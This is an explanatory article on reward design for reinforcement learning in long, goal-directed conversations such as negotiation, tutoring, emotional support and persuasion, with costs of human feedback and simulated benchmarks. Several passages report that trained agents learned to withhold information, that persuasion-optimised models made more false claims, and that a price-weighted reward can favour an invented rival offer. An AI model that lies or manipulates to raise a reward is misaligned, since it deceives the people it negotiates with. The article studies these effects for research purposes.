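# Reward signals for long conversations with a goal: why they are hard to define and costly to collect, and how simulated benchmarks supply them

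## Conversation as a reinforcement learning problem

Reinforcement learning is a family of training methods in which a model tries something, receives a numerical rating of the result, and changes so that highly rated behaviour becomes more likely. Companies that build language models routinely use it to improve single answers. A growing number of studies apply it to long conversations with a goal, such as haggling over a price, teaching a topic or supporting someone in distress.

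Ratings for long conversations with a goal are hard to obtain. Success may become clear only after many exchanges, and people can disagree about what counts as success. Paying people to hold and rate thousands of conversations is slow and expensive. Even a reliable final rating doesn't show which of the model's remarks led to it. Many researchers therefore train models in simulated social benchmarks, where a language model plays the other person and the rating comes from a program, another model acting as judge, or the simulated person.

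### An antique chair for $100

A small bargaining problem can introduce the vocabulary of reinforcement learning. It is taken, with some additions, from *SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark in which language models play characters with private social goals. *SOTOPIA* describes one person selling an antique chair for $100 on a patio and another who is interested in it. The buyer's goal is to pay $80, the seller's is to get $90, and neither sees the other's goal.

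Those two figures are targets, and the original scenario sets no limits. We therefore assume that the seller would accept as little as $75 rather than keep the chair, and that the buyer would pay up to $95 rather than go without it. Both sides then prefer any price between $75 and $95 to no deal, and the conversation determines the price within that range. The seller is the model being trained.

### The formal model

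The *policy* is the model in training, treated as a rule for choosing the next utterance given the conversation so far. The notation π(a | s) means the probability of utterance a given history s. If the buyer asks "Would you take $80?", the policy might assign some probability to accepting, some to countering with $92, and a little to ending the conversation.

A *turn* is one party's contribution, and an *episode* is one complete conversation. In SOTOPIA the parties alternate, and an episode ends when one of them leaves or when 20 turns have passed. Zhou and colleagues chose that cap because people normally finished most of the tasks within it. The *horizon* is the number of turns between an utterance and the result it helps to bring about. If a remark about the chair's condition on turn 2 sways a price agreed on turn 11, the horizon is nine turns. (Many papers also use the word for the maximum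 length of an episode.)

The *reward* is the number that training is meant to increase. For the chair, a simple reward is the sale price divided by the asking price, or zero if there is no deal. If the asking price is $100, a sale at $90 gives a reward of 0.90. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (Jiang, Samanta and colleagues, 2025) uses this ratio for a simulated vendor of second-hand goods. Every turn before the agreement has a reward of zero.

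The *return* from a given turn is the sum of the rewards from that turn on, in which a *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks the later ones. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return from the start:

J(π) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … + γ^(T−1)r_T ]

Here r₁ is the reward after the policy's first utterance, T is the number of utterances it makes, and E is the average over all possible conversations. *LMRL Gym* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2023), a set of eight text tasks for comparing training methods, gives the same objective. It counts every token (a word or piece of a word) as an action, whereas Jiang and colleagues count whole utterances.

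The discount factor, γ, affects which behaviour is best. Suppose a seller can earn a reward of 0.80 by selling at $80 on its first turn, or 0.90 by selling at $90 on its third. The later sale is better if γ = 1, but with γ = 0.9 it is worth only 0.9² × 0.90, or about 0.73, so the earlier sale is better. Jiang and colleagues set γ to 0.9 to favour efficient deals. Their negotiators' conversations became shorter, averaging three to five turns in most of the six tasks by the last round of training. The deals also improved when measured without the discount. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction*, set γ to 1 because dialogues are finite.

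### The other person as the environment

Reinforcement learning needs a *transition rule*, which determines what situation follows an action. In the thermostat example from the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the rule is the physics of the room, so turning on the heater raises the temperature. In the chair negotiation, the next situation depends on how the buyer answers the seller. The new state is the old history plus both utterances. The buyer's answer x is drawn from a distribution P(x | s, a), so the same counter-offer of $92 may bring a yes, a joke, a lower bid or a goodbye.

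Jiang and colleagues begin their argument with a practical consequence of this, which is that a model can't produce a negotiation alone, as it can an essay, because something has to answer after each turn. Real users are rarely available inside a training loop, so a simulated partner answers instead.

SOTOPIA formally defines the conversation as a game between several agents, in which the transition rule only appends each new action to the history. This agrees with the single-agent description as long as the buyer's habits stay fixed, because the transition probabilities P then account for those habits. If the buyer is also learning, P changes during training, and a line that worked on earlier buyers may stop working.

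The seller also cannot see part of the state. The buyer's next reply depends on the history and on the buyer's private goal, but the seller sees only the history, which makes the problem *partially observable*. Wang, Chen and colleagues define the state as the history h and the hidden goal g, and make the partner's reply depend on both. In *Unlocking Proactivity in Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), a hidden user profile, new in each episode, determines everything the simulated user does until a final decision to accept or reject.

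Suppose two buyers with different hidden goals both open with $80. One would go up to $95, and the other will pay no more than $80. Their histories are identical, so the seller's policy has to treat them alike. Accepting earns 0.80 from each. Insisting on $90 earns 0.90 from the flexible buyer and nothing from the firm one, so it is better on average only if more than eight in nine buyers are flexible. Asking how the buyer plans to use the chair earns nothing by itself, but the answer may reveal which kind of buyer it is, which benefits the seller some turns later. Some researchers, including Jiang and colleagues, treat the history itself as the state and the problem as an ordinary Markov decision process, the standard model without hidden parts. In that version, the transition rule averages over the buyer's private goal.

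### How a policy learns

The simplest method, *behaviour cloning*, uses no reward. Developers collect example conversations and train the model to predict what the speaker said next. The trained model is fluent, but it also copies the speakers' habits, including making poor bargains. Keeping only the successful examples helps a little. When Jiang and colleagues trained a model to imitate its own messages from negotiations that had ended in agreement, its average discounted return in the second-hand sales task rose from 0.36 to 0.41, while their reward-based method reached 0.55.

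*Policy-gradient* methods do use the reward. The policy holds a batch of conversations, and training then raises the probability of utterances that led to a better return than expected and lowers the probability of the others. The size of each change is proportional to the *advantage*, which is the return minus a baseline representing the expected return. Two common algorithms differ mainly in how they get the baseline.

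PPO (proximal policy optimization) trains a second network, the value network, to estimate the expected return from any point in a conversation. It also limits each update. In one typical setting, the objective offers no further gain once an utterance has become more than 20 per cent more likely than before. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) has no value network and instead compares several attempts from the same starting point. Suppose four chair negotiations receive rewards of 0.90, 0.80, 0.80 and 0. Their mean is 0.625 and their standard deviation about 0.36, so the best attempt gets an advantage of about +0.76 and the failed one −1.72. In the plainest version, every utterance in the failed attempt gets the same −1.72, even the sensible ones, which is why researchers have developed methods of *credit assignment* to divide an outcome among turns.

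Researchers disagree about which baseline suits dialogue. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SocialRL*, prefer PPO, which uses a value network as its baseline. By turn seven, one negotiation may be close to a deal and another close to collapse, but a group average gives both the same baseline. They show mathematically that this mismatch adds noise to the updates, and they expect the problem to be worse in longer dialogues. Wang, Chen and colleagues warn instead that the value network is hard to train because people with the same goal respond so differently. Both points are sound, and the choice depends on whether a usable value network can be trained for the task.

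Training methods also differ in where the conversations come from. *Online* training generates new ones with the current policy, so it needs a conversation partner throughout. *Offline* training uses a fixed log. This is cheaper, but if the seller in the log offered $92, the log doesn't show how the buyer would have responded to $85. Jiang and colleagues use an approach between the two that resembles commercial practice. They deploy a policy, record a batch of 400 conversations, retrain on that batch and then repeat the process. In their experiments, a language model acts as the partner during recording, and retraining uses no partner.

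Developers train a *reward model* to predict raters' judgments on a limited set of texts, then use it to score everything the policy produces, so that raters don't have to judge each new text. The judgments are usually comparisons. Under the common Bradley–Terry assumption, the probability that a rater prefers text y to text z is σ(r(y) − r(z)), where r is the score that the reward model learns and σ is the logistic function, which turns any difference into a probability. Because r only approximates what raters want, training the policy hard to maximise r can raise the score while quality stalls or falls, a problem called *over-optimisation*. Developers usually limit this by penalising the policy for drifting far from the model it started as.

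### Scoring one reply or the whole conversation

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique used to train the first ChatGPT, typically treats a single reply as a whole episode. The model answers a prompt from a dataset, the reward model scores the answer, and the episode ends. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that the answer does not affect the next prompt, so there is usually no transition rule, no discounting and a horizon of one step. Developers can apply the same method to a dialogue by treating each turn as a separate prompt, but the policy then learns to give the reply that looks best at that moment.

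In the chair negotiation, that habit can cost the seller money. Suppose the buyer opens by asking for the lowest price the seller would take. The seller could disclose the true limit, $75, or could repeat the asking price, mention the chair's good condition and ask what the buyer had in mind. A rater who sees only this exchange has good reason to prefer the disclosure, which is frank and answers the question. But a buyer who knows that $75 is enough has no reason to offer more, so the return is 0.75. Suppose, for illustration, that after the counter-question nine buyers in ten settle at $88 and the tenth walks away. The expected return is then 0.79, so the evasive reply is better. This ranking depends on how heavily later rewards are discounted. If the haggling takes two more of the seller's turns and γ is 0.9, the expected return drops to about 0.64 and disclosure is better.

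Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, describe the opposite case: a seller who asks too high a price can look mistaken but be following a strategy that raises the final price. They argue that raters cannot judge such moves from a single turn, because a move's value depends on what both sides do next. To test this, they simulated lessons in which a teacher model explains a topic to a student model with its own learning preferences. One version of RLHF trained the teacher on comparisons of single replies, with the judge told to consider each reply's effect on the whole conversation. The other trained it on comparisons of complete lessons. A large language model preferred the lessons of the teacher trained on complete lessons 55 per cent of the time when the teachers had 770 million parameters, and 82 per cent when they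 had 3 billion. Because models supplied both the students and the preferences, the result is evidence about the training signal but little evidence about teaching real pupils.

Training on single replies can improve whole conversations if the reward for each reply accounts for what happens later. Jiang and colleagues train a model to predict Q(s, a), the expected return if the policy gives reply a in situation s and then carries on as usual. They then run ordinary single-reply GRPO with the predicted Q as the reward. In the chair example, disclosing the $75 would lower Q, however pleasant the reply sounds, because low prices tend to follow. Jiang and colleagues prove that if the new policy's replies have at least as high an expected Q as the old policy's in every situation, the new policy does at least as well over whole conversations. In practice Q is an estimate, and the guarantee weakens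 as its errors grow.

The measured benefit varies a good deal between tasks. Compared with a version that scored each turn in isolation, the long-view method raised the discounted return from 0.58 to 0.70 in a task about dividing books, hats and balls, and from 0.28 to 0.35 in a job negotiation over five issues. In the second-hand sales task, which is the closest to the chair example, the scores were 0.54 and 0.55, probably because haggling over a single price leaves little to plan when the discount rewards finishing quickly.

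A reward for the whole conversation also does not guarantee a better policy. It measures whether the conversation achieved its goal, but it arrives only once, at the end, so it gives the policy little to learn from. *SocialRL* (Wang et al.) compared methods on social scenarios using the same 7-billion-parameter model. A method that learned from final outcomes across many turns achieved 41.6 per cent of its goals on average, as scored by a judge model, while one that optimised single utterances with more detailed rewards achieved 48.6 per cent. The paper's own system, which combines multi-turn training with rewards at every turn, achieved 52.3 per cent.

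When training on long-term reward works, it can teach a model to withhold information, as in the chair example. Jiang and colleagues had a language model compare 300 pairs of negotiations from before and after training. In the job negotiation, the recruiter revealed its private priorities in 10.7 per cent of conversations after training, down from 24.7 per cent. In the task with books, hats and balls, the policy disclosed how it valued the items in 57 per cent of conversations, down from 71 per cent, and used what its partner had disclosed in 91 per cent, up from 83 per cent. The reward depended only on the final deal and the time it took, not on how much the policy disclosed.

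## What counts as reaching the goal of a conversation

So far, the reward in the chair negotiation has been the sale price divided by the asking price. This is easy to compute, but the seller may also want a satisfied buyer, a good reputation in the neighbourhood or another sale next month, and the ratio measures none of these. Whoever trains the policy has to decide which of these goals to include in the reward.

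### Five ways to score a sale

A reward for a conversation could measure at least five things:

- The *result* is what the parties have achieved when the conversation ends, such as an agreed price.
- *Satisfaction* is how the other person rates the experience. A thumbs-up button collects a crude version of it.
- *Engagement* is how long the other person keeps talking.
- The *relationship* is how the two people stand afterwards, including whether they trust each other and would deal with each other again.
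- *Later benefit* is whatever good the conversation does after it is over, to either party.

Suppose the chair negotiation could end in four ways. In the first, the buyer and seller chat about restoring furniture and settle on $85, and the buyer returns that month for a $40 lamp. In the second, the buyer refuses to pay more than $76 until the seller invents a rival offer, then pays $80 and learns a few days later that the offer was made up. In the third, all 20 turns pass without a deal, but the buyer measures the room, calls the next day and buys the chair and a table for $150. In the fourth, the seller mentions that the chair comes from a workshop whose furniture the buyer collects, and the delighted buyer pays $90 and leaves.

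The table scores each ending, with its rank in brackets. Apart from the chair prices, the figures are illustrative.

| Ending | Result (price ÷ asking price) | Buyer's satisfaction that evening (1–10) | Engagement (turns) | Relationship after a week (1–10) | Later benefit (seller's income from the buyer in a month) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly deal at $85 | 0.85 (2) | 7 (3) | 14 (2) | 9 (1) | $125 (2) |
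| Deal at $80 after an invented offer | 0.80 (3) | 8 (2) | 8 (3) | 2 (4) | $80 (4) |
| No deal, but a call the next day | 0 (4) | 3 (4) | 20 (1) | 7 (2) | $150 (1) |
| Deal at $90 with a delighted buyer | 0.90 (1) | 10 (1) | 6 (4) | 6 (3) | $90 (3) |

No two measures rank the conversations in the same order. The conversation without a deal ranks last by result and first by later benefit, because the buyer calls after the episode ends. A policy trained on the result would learn to avoid the conversation that earns the seller the most money. The deal with the invented offer ranks second by satisfaction because the buyer paid the $80 they had hoped to pay and had not yet discovered the lie, but they would rate it very differently a week later.

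It isn't obvious whether more engagement is better. The owner of a companionship app may want long conversations, while an airline wants short ones on its help line. Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, ran a competition with about 120,000 negotiations between AI agents and counted fewer turns as better.

Studies of human negotiators have found similar gaps between the measures. In *What do people value when they negotiate?*, Curhan, Elfenbein and Xu had 104 business students negotiate a sale of recycling equipment, with points for the terms each side obtained. The points correlated at only 0.25 with how the students felt about their result, and not significantly with their feelings about themselves, the process or the relationship. Weeks later, the students rated their past counterparts as possible teammates for an exercise that counted towards their grade.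 Their feelings after the negotiation predicted these ratings, but the points did not.

In a two-round experiment, Curhan, Elfenbein and Eisenkraft (2010, *The objective value of subjective value*) found that negotiators who felt better after the first round got better financial results in the second, even after accounting for their first-round results. Satisfaction may therefore be an early, imperfect sign of later benefit.

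### A tutor and a sympathetic listener

In teaching, satisfaction is a less reliable guide. Suppose a pupil is stuck on an equation and the tutor dictates the solution line by line. The pupil writes down the right answer and leaves relieved, so the conversation scores well on both result and satisfaction. But the pupil can't solve a similar equation a week later. Only a measure of later benefit, such as a test on new problems, would detect the failure.

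Easier measures can reward the wrong kind of teaching. *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Dialogue Strategy Selection* (Walker, 2000) describes a tutor for beginning programmers that Biermann and Long planned in 1996. They intended to base its reward on how quickly students responded to an instruction, because they assumed that a slow response meant mental strain and that teaching should keep strain low. A tutor that gave away every answer would probably score well, because students can copy answers quickly.

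Emotional support raises a related problem, since a person can feel comforted without getting any help. Hong, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Interactive Dialogue Agents via Reinforcement Learning on Hindsight Regenerations*, asked 15 people to discuss a problem, such as depression or a job crisis, with several AI agents. Two agents tied for the highest comfort rating, at 3.5 out of 5. One of them also had the best score for helpfulness in finding solutions, 4.2, while the other, which mostly expressed sympathy, had the worst, 2.7.

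The official reward in that study was how much the strength of the person's negative emotion fell, on a five-point scale, between the start and end of the conversation. The average drop was 1.7 points for the more helpful agent and 1.1 for the sympathetic one. These figures are rough because the study had so few people, but they suggest that the choice of question matters, since a reward based on comfort alone would have scored the two agents equally. The sympathetic agent did not necessarily fail, because some people come to a conversation for comfort and would rather be listened to than given suggestions.

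### PARADISE: deriving the weights from users' ratings

When several measures matter, a designer has to decide how much each one counts. One option is to ask users how satisfied they were and calculate which features of the conversations went with high ratings. Walker, Litman and colleagues (1997), in *PARADISE*, proposed this method for evaluating telephone systems that give out information such as train times. Their formula is:

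Performance = α · N(κ) − Σ wᵢ · N(cᵢ)

Here κ (kappa) measures task success and each cᵢ is a cost, such as the number of utterances or of *repairs* (utterances used to clear up misunderstandings). N puts these measures on a common scale by subtracting each one's average and dividing by its standard deviation. Linear regression finds the weights α and wᵢ that best predict users' satisfaction ratings.

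Kappa measures how accurately details were conveyed, adjusted for chance: κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E)), where P(A) is the share of details conveyed correctly and P(E) is the share expected to be correct by chance. If a train service gets 79.5 per cent of cities and times right, and chance alone would produce 7.9 per cent, κ is about 0.78.

Walker and colleagues illustrate the method with invented data from 16 callers to two train services. Service A checks each detail with a separate question. Service B builds the check into its next question, which is faster but leaves more errors. The regression gives:

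Performance = 0.40 · N(κ) − 0.78 · N(repairs)

In these data κ averages 0.75, with a standard deviation of 0.35, and repairs average 18.5, with a standard deviation of 12.3. One caller to service A gets every detail right (κ = 1) but needs 30 repairs. Success adds 0.29 to the score and the repairs subtract 0.73, for a total of −0.44. A caller to service B ends up with some wrong details (κ = 0.46) after 18 repairs. The errors subtract 0.33 and the slightly below-average number of repairs adds 0.03, for a total of −0.30. The formula therefore ranks the call that ended with wrong information above the one that ended with the right information, as did the invented callers, who rated them 2 and 1 out of 6, respectively. Overall, service B scores 0.44 and service A −0.44, although A is more accurate.

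Walker later used a formula of this kind as a training reward for ELVIS, a system that read people's email to them over the phone. She fitted it to 219 calls by 73 people and trained a policy on the scores. Six new users then tried the policy, and their average satisfaction was 31.7 out of 40, compared with 27.5 in the training calls. Their calls averaged 369 seconds instead of 312, so a reward that only penalised length might not have reflected the improvement. Walker notes that a reward for completing the task would have shown no difference between the strategies, because callers could finish their tasks with any of them.

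A formula fitted to past calls describes which features accompanied satisfaction, but a policy trained to produce those features may not satisfy callers. The ELVIS formula explained 39 per cent of the variation in satisfaction, yet it gave a positive weight to the share of utterances in which the system told callers it hadn't understood them. Callers probably didn't like being told this. The weight is hard to interpret because the formula also includes a measure of how well the system recognised speech, which overlaps with these rejections. A policy that can choose its own wording might still learn to tell callers more often that it hasn't understood them.

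According to the *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019), PARADISE can predict ratings but can't distinguish between groups of users. If half the callers want speed and half want careful checking, a single set of weights may not match any caller's preferences. The review *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021) reports that researchers now use PARADISE mainly as a baseline for newer methods.

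### From several aims to one number

Most designers choose the weights themselves. A common reward for systems that help people find a restaurant or a laptop is 20 points for success minus one point per turn. With these weights, raising the chance of success by ten percentage points offsets two extra turns, because 10 per cent of 20 is 2.

Ultes, Budzianowski and colleagues (2017), in *Reward-Balancing for Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems using Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether 20 was a sensible reward for success. If the reward is too high, they explain, the policy tends to irritate users with repeated questions. If it is too low, the policy offers unsuitable options before the user's needs are clear. They trained policies on simulated users in six domains, measured how success and length changed with the weights, and picked a balance by hand for each domain. Their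 success rewards ranged from 14 to 47. For laptops, a reward of 47 raised the success rate from 44.6 to 54.6 per cent and the average length from 7.5 to 8.7 turns. For restaurants in Cambridge, a reward of 14 lowered the success rate from 88.8 to 86.2 per cent, which they attribute to a failure of their selection method.

Older rewards for open-ended chat used similar weighted sums. One gave a weight of 0.25 to how easy a reply was to answer, 0.25 to the flow of information and 0.5 to coherence. Cuayáhuitl, Ryu and colleagues (2018), in *A Study on Dialogue Reward Prediction for Open-Ended Conversational Agents*, review several such formulas and conclude that it is unclear which is best.

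Equal weights still leave the designer with a decision, because the ranking can depend on how each measure is scaled. *SOTOPIA-RL* (Yu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) rescales each measure so that its lowest score becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1, then takes a weighted average. Applying this method with equal weights to the result and relationship scores of the four chair endings gives the friendly deal 0.97 and the delighted buyer 0.79. If the conversation without a deal is left out, the lowest result is 0.80 instead of 0, so rescaling makes the gap between $85 and $90 much larger. The friendly deal then drops to 0.75 while the delighted buyer stays at 0.79, which reverses their order even though neither deal has changed.

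In a weighted sum, enough of one good can also make up for any shortage of another. If the price has any positive weight, some price is high enough to justify a lie. A designer who finds this unacceptable can set a *hard limit*, for instance by requiring the policy to maximise the price without making any false statements, which rules out the invented offer however much it would raise the price.

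Hard limits have problems too. Requiring a satisfaction score of at least 8 would exclude the friendly deal, which scored 7, and admit the deal based on a lie, which scored 8. A limit also doesn't reward the policy for exceeding the minimum. And if the designer enforces the limit with a penalty, it becomes another weighted term in the reward, which a higher price can outweigh. The invented offer raised the price from $76 to $80, which is worth 0.04 in reward. If a lie detector catches one such lie in 20 and the penalty is 0.5, the expected penalty is only 0.025, so the policy still earns more by lying. The penalty would have to exceed 0.8 for honesty to earn more.

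### Does every reward encode a choice of values?

These difficulties suggest a more general argument:

1. The goals of a conversation conflict, so an ending that is better by one measure can be worse by another.
2. No way of weighting the goals is neutral, because any exchange rate favours some interests over others.
3. Every reward therefore encodes a choice of values.

A reward with a single measure doesn't escape the argument, because it gives every other measure a weight of zero.

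The goals may conflict less than the chair example implies. Yu and colleagues trained models on three of SOTOPIA's seven scoring dimensions: reaching the goal, maintaining the relationship and seeking knowledge. Before this training, the model scored 6.76 out of 10 for reaching its goal. Rewarding only the relationship raised that score to 7.24, about the same as the 7.21 from rewarding only the goal. Rewarding all three raised it to 7.81, and the exact weights made little difference. If the scores generally rise together, a designer can choose almost any reasonable weights and get a similar policy.

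In the same results, however, training on the goal alone did not improve the relationship score, which stayed at 2.49. A single judge model also scored all the dimensions, and a model that rates a conversation favorably overall may score it higher on every dimension.

In the negotiation competition, participants wrote instructions for the agents, and Vaccaro and colleagues measured how much each set of instructions emphasised warmth. In negotiations over several issues, warm agents earned more points overall because they reached agreement more often. Among the negotiations that ended in agreement, they earned fewer points than cold agents. Being friendly helps a seller close a deal but can make it earn less from that deal, so the aims of being friendly and earning more conflict in some parts of a conversation and not in others. This is enough for the first premise, which only requires that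 conflicts sometimes occur.

The weights in PARADISE are not neutral, even though they come from users and not from the designer. The designer has already decided that users' satisfaction is what matters, that they should report it straight after the call, and that everyone's rating counts equally. In the chair sale, this method would favour the invented offer over the friendly deal. These decisions determine whose interests count. They may be reasonable, and letting users set the weights is easier to defend than guessing them.

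Some endings can be ranked without choosing weights. The deal with the delighted buyer beats the deal with the invented offer on result, satisfaction, relationship and later benefit, so anyone who cares about any of these, and doesn't value long conversations for their own sake, will prefer it. Weights matter only when each ending is better in some respect, as with the friendly deal and the deal with the delighted buyer.

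The argument that defining success is a choice of values seems least convincing for tasks with a clear right answer. If a traveller wants the cheapest direct flight to Lisbon on Tuesday morning, a flight-booking benchmark can check the booking record, and almost nobody would dispute what the record should contain. Defining success is still a choice of values here, but saying so is hardly informative, because the only value involved is that the traveller should get what they asked for.

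People again disagree about what counts as success when the traveller's request leaves something open. Walker and colleagues acknowledge that their success measure gives the same score to an agent that suggests a local train and one that suggests an express. A designer also has to decide how many questions the agent may ask before it books, and whether it should mention a flight an hour later at half the price.

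Even a simple yes-or-no result involves a decision about whose success counts. *Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning* used a reward of +1 for a completed task and −1 otherwise to train NJFun, a telephone service for finding things to do in New Jersey. Completion rose from 52 to 64 per cent after training, just short of conventional statistical significance, and users' ratings did not change significantly. The results differed between new and experienced users. Completion rose from 46 to 69 per cent on people's third to sixth tasks but fell from 66 to 55 per cent on their first two, although this drop could be due to chance. A service used mostly by first-time callers might therefore have done better with the policy it had before training.

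The argument therefore holds for every reward, but it matters more for the tutor or the sympathetic listener, where it affects what the policy is trained to do, than for the flight, where it affects details.

### When a countable result is noisy

A result that people agree on and can count may still make a poor reward. In a second experiment, Hong and colleagues trained agents to persuade people to donate to the charity Save the Children. The reward was the amount the person agreed to give, up to $2, and people kept whatever they didn't donate. No one has to judge a dollar amount, but Hong and colleagues call this reward "inherently very noisy" because it depends on the donor's personality.

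The best agent obtained an average of $0.57 from real people, and the next best obtained $0.52. The standard deviations were $0.75 and $0.62, so individual donations varied far more than the two agents' averages did. The plan was for 15 people to talk to each agent three times, giving 45 conversations per agent. With 45 conversations each, the five-cent difference has a standard error of about 15 cents, so the study can't show which agent was more persuasive. Reliably detecting a real difference of five cents would take roughly 3,000 conversations with each agent, even if every conversation involved a different person.

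The same noise affects training, because a clumsy appeal to a generous person can get a higher reward than an excellent appeal to someone who never donates. These errors average out only over many conversations.

Hong and colleagues therefore also tested the agents on simulated donors. They prompted a language model to play one of four personalities (philanthropic, caring, unfriendly or sceptical) and ran 400 conversations per agent. The best agent averaged $0.85 and the next best $0.64, with standard deviations of $0.27 and $0.21. The difference was clear partly because there were more conversations, and partly because the simulated donors' gifts varied about a third as much as those of real people. They may have varied less because four short personality descriptions leave out most of what makes one person give $2 and another nothing.

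## Getting reward from people

Hong and colleagues only had to compare finished agents in their donation study, but they still ran most of the conversations with simulated donors. Training a policy on human reward takes far more conversations, because new ones are needed as the policy changes.

### What one training run would cost

Suppose a developer trains a negotiator with GRPO on 100 scenarios, one of which is the chair sale. At each of 200 training steps, the policy holds eight conversations in every scenario so that the algorithm can compare the attempts. That makes 8 × 100 × 200 = 160,000 conversations. If each lasts 10 minutes, people would spend about 26,700 hours talking to the policy. At $15 an hour, one run would cost $400,000.

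Ten minutes is a realistic length for a conversation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had British adults discuss politics with language models, and the conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Their three experiments, probably the largest study of AI persuasion at the time, took just over five months and produced about 91,000 conversations in which a model tried to persuade someone. The imagined training run needs about three-quarters more conversations than that.

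Developers also usually train more than once. *Harmonizing Dense and Sparse Signals in Multi-turn RL* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) compares six versions of a sales agent trained by reinforcement learning. At the price above, six runs would cost $2.4 million. With 50 people talking at a time, each run would take 22 days without a break.

Reusing a few thousand recorded conversations would be much cheaper, but like any fixed log, they don't show how people would answer remarks that only the new policy makes. In principle, the developer can partly correct for the change in policy by giving more weight to recordings that the new policy would be more likely than the old one to produce. These weights multiply from turn to turn, so a few recordings can dominate the average after a modest change in the policy. A conversation counts about 6.2 times (1.2¹⁰) if the new policy is 20 per cent more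 likely to make each of the seller's ten remarks, but only 0.11 times (0.8¹⁰) if it is 20 per cent less likely.

The correction also requires the probabilities that the original model assigned to its own words. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, trained on public logs of conversations with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, for which those probabilities aren't available. They used an approximation instead, which they acknowledge is biased. Developers can safely reuse a batch for a few small updates, but then they need a new one.

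Each conversation also yields only one outcome. A rater who compares single replies might make ten judgments in ten minutes, while a buyer who haggles for that long produces one price.

Researchers have long looked for cheaper labels. Cuayáhuitl and colleagues avoided paying raters by replacing some of the replies in conversations between people with random ones. They scored each conversation as the number of genuine replies minus the number of random ones. This score can teach a model to recognise incoherence, but it doesn't measure whether a speaker achieved their goal, such as a seller getting a good price.

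### Asking only when the model is unsure

If a policy succeeds nine times in ten, most users who rate it will give the same answer. In *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Su, Gašić and colleagues (2016) therefore asked for a rating only when they couldn't predict it. Their telephone system told paid callers about restaurants in Cambridge, England.

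After each call, a neural network condensed the conversation into 64 numbers. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an uncertainty with each prediction, then predicted whether the caller would report success. Once training was under way, the system asked callers whether they had found everything they wanted only if the predicted probability of success was between 15 and 85 per cent. Otherwise it used the prediction as the rating. The reward was the usual 20 points for success, minus one point per turn.

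Over three training runs, the system asked for 454 ratings in 2,550 calls. In the later part of training, 90.9 per cent of callers reported success, compared with 87.1 per cent for a policy that learned from every caller's rating. Su and colleagues think fewer ratings worked better because their model allowed for callers' mistakes. Some callers forgot part of their task, and others answered carelessly.

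The predictions were much worse for failed calls. Of the 204 failed calls that the system didn't ask about, the model classified only 52 per cent as failures, so the policy received a reward for success after nearly 100 of them. As the policy improved, failures became rarer and the model had fewer examples of them to learn from.

This method reduces the number of ratings needed, but people still had to make all 2,550 calls. In the $400,000 example, nearly all the money pays for talking, so asking for 82 per cent fewer ratings would save very little. The method is more useful for a service that people already use, where the main drawback of asking for ratings is that it annoys them.

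Su and colleagues also tested a success predictor that was trained on 1,000 simulated dialogues and needed no ratings from callers. Between the 400th and 500th calls, the policy trained with this predictor succeeded 89.0 per cent of the time and the policy trained with their own method 91.7 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. They preferred real callers partly because building a simulated user was expensive. That reason is weaker now that a developer can ask a language model to play the caller.

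### Rewarding a change of opinion

Researchers can measure persuasion without asking anyone to judge the conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues asked people to rate their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a model. They trained a reward model on 56,283 of these conversations to predict the outcome from the conversation so far.

At each turn, the chat model wrote 12 or 20 possible replies, and the system sent the one that the reward model predicted would be most persuasive. This was selection rather than reinforcement learning, because the chat model did not change, but a developer could use the same predictions as a training reward. The approach avoids two of the problems described above. The researchers needed to collect the conversations only once, which would cost about $140,000 at the rates in the illustration, and the reward model used one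 measurement at the end of each conversation to learn to make a prediction for every reply.

Selecting among candidate replies increased the persuasive effect of two open-weight Llama models by an average of 2.32 percentage points. The effect of the smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, rose from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The most advanced models gained only 0.63 points on average, possibly because their candidate replies were too similar for the choice to matter much.

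The reward model was trained on conversations with GPT-4o but still helped the Llama models, so conversations collected with one model can sometimes be useful for another. But the system only chose among replies that the chat model would already have written. Reinforcement learning would push the policy towards replies unlike any in the original data, and the reward model's predictions for those replies may be wrong.

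Hackenburg and colleagues also found that selection lowered the share of accurate claims in the Llama models' conversations by 2.22 percentage points. The reward did not penalise false claims. The inaccuracies seem to be a side effect of making more claims, which persuaded people. When the researchers told a model to make up information, it made more false claims but did not become significantly more persuasive. A developer could therefore penalise false claims without necessarily losing much persuasiveness.

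The researchers also measured the effect straight after the conversation. When they contacted people again a month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's original effect remained. A reward model trained on the immediate change can't distinguish an argument that people will still accept a month later from one they will have forgotten.

### Rewarding a sale

A completed sale is an appealing reward because a company already records it and cares about it directly. Yang and colleagues, several of whom work for the Chinese services company Meituan, used "conversion" as the main reward for their sales agent. In training, the agent talked to a simulated customer, and a judge model decided whether that customer intended to buy. The researchers considered it too risky to train on real customers, who also provide too little feedback. The reward also included a penalty for breaking rules, such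 as making false promises.

The agent learned from 31,000 real sales conversations before reinforcement learning, and the simulated customer was trained on 10,000 samples from live service. The method achieved a conversion rate of 24.44 per cent with simulated customers, compared with 22.88 per cent for GRPO and 22.23 per cent before reinforcement learning.

To support these figures, Yang and colleagues compared simulated and real conversion rates across 50 combinations of product category and customer type. They found a correlation of 0.97 and concluded that improvements in simulation are very likely to carry over to real sales. This conclusion is too strong, because some products are easier to sell than others regardless of who sells them. A simulator that reproduces those differences will show a high correlation even if it can't predict the effect of a new sales tactic.

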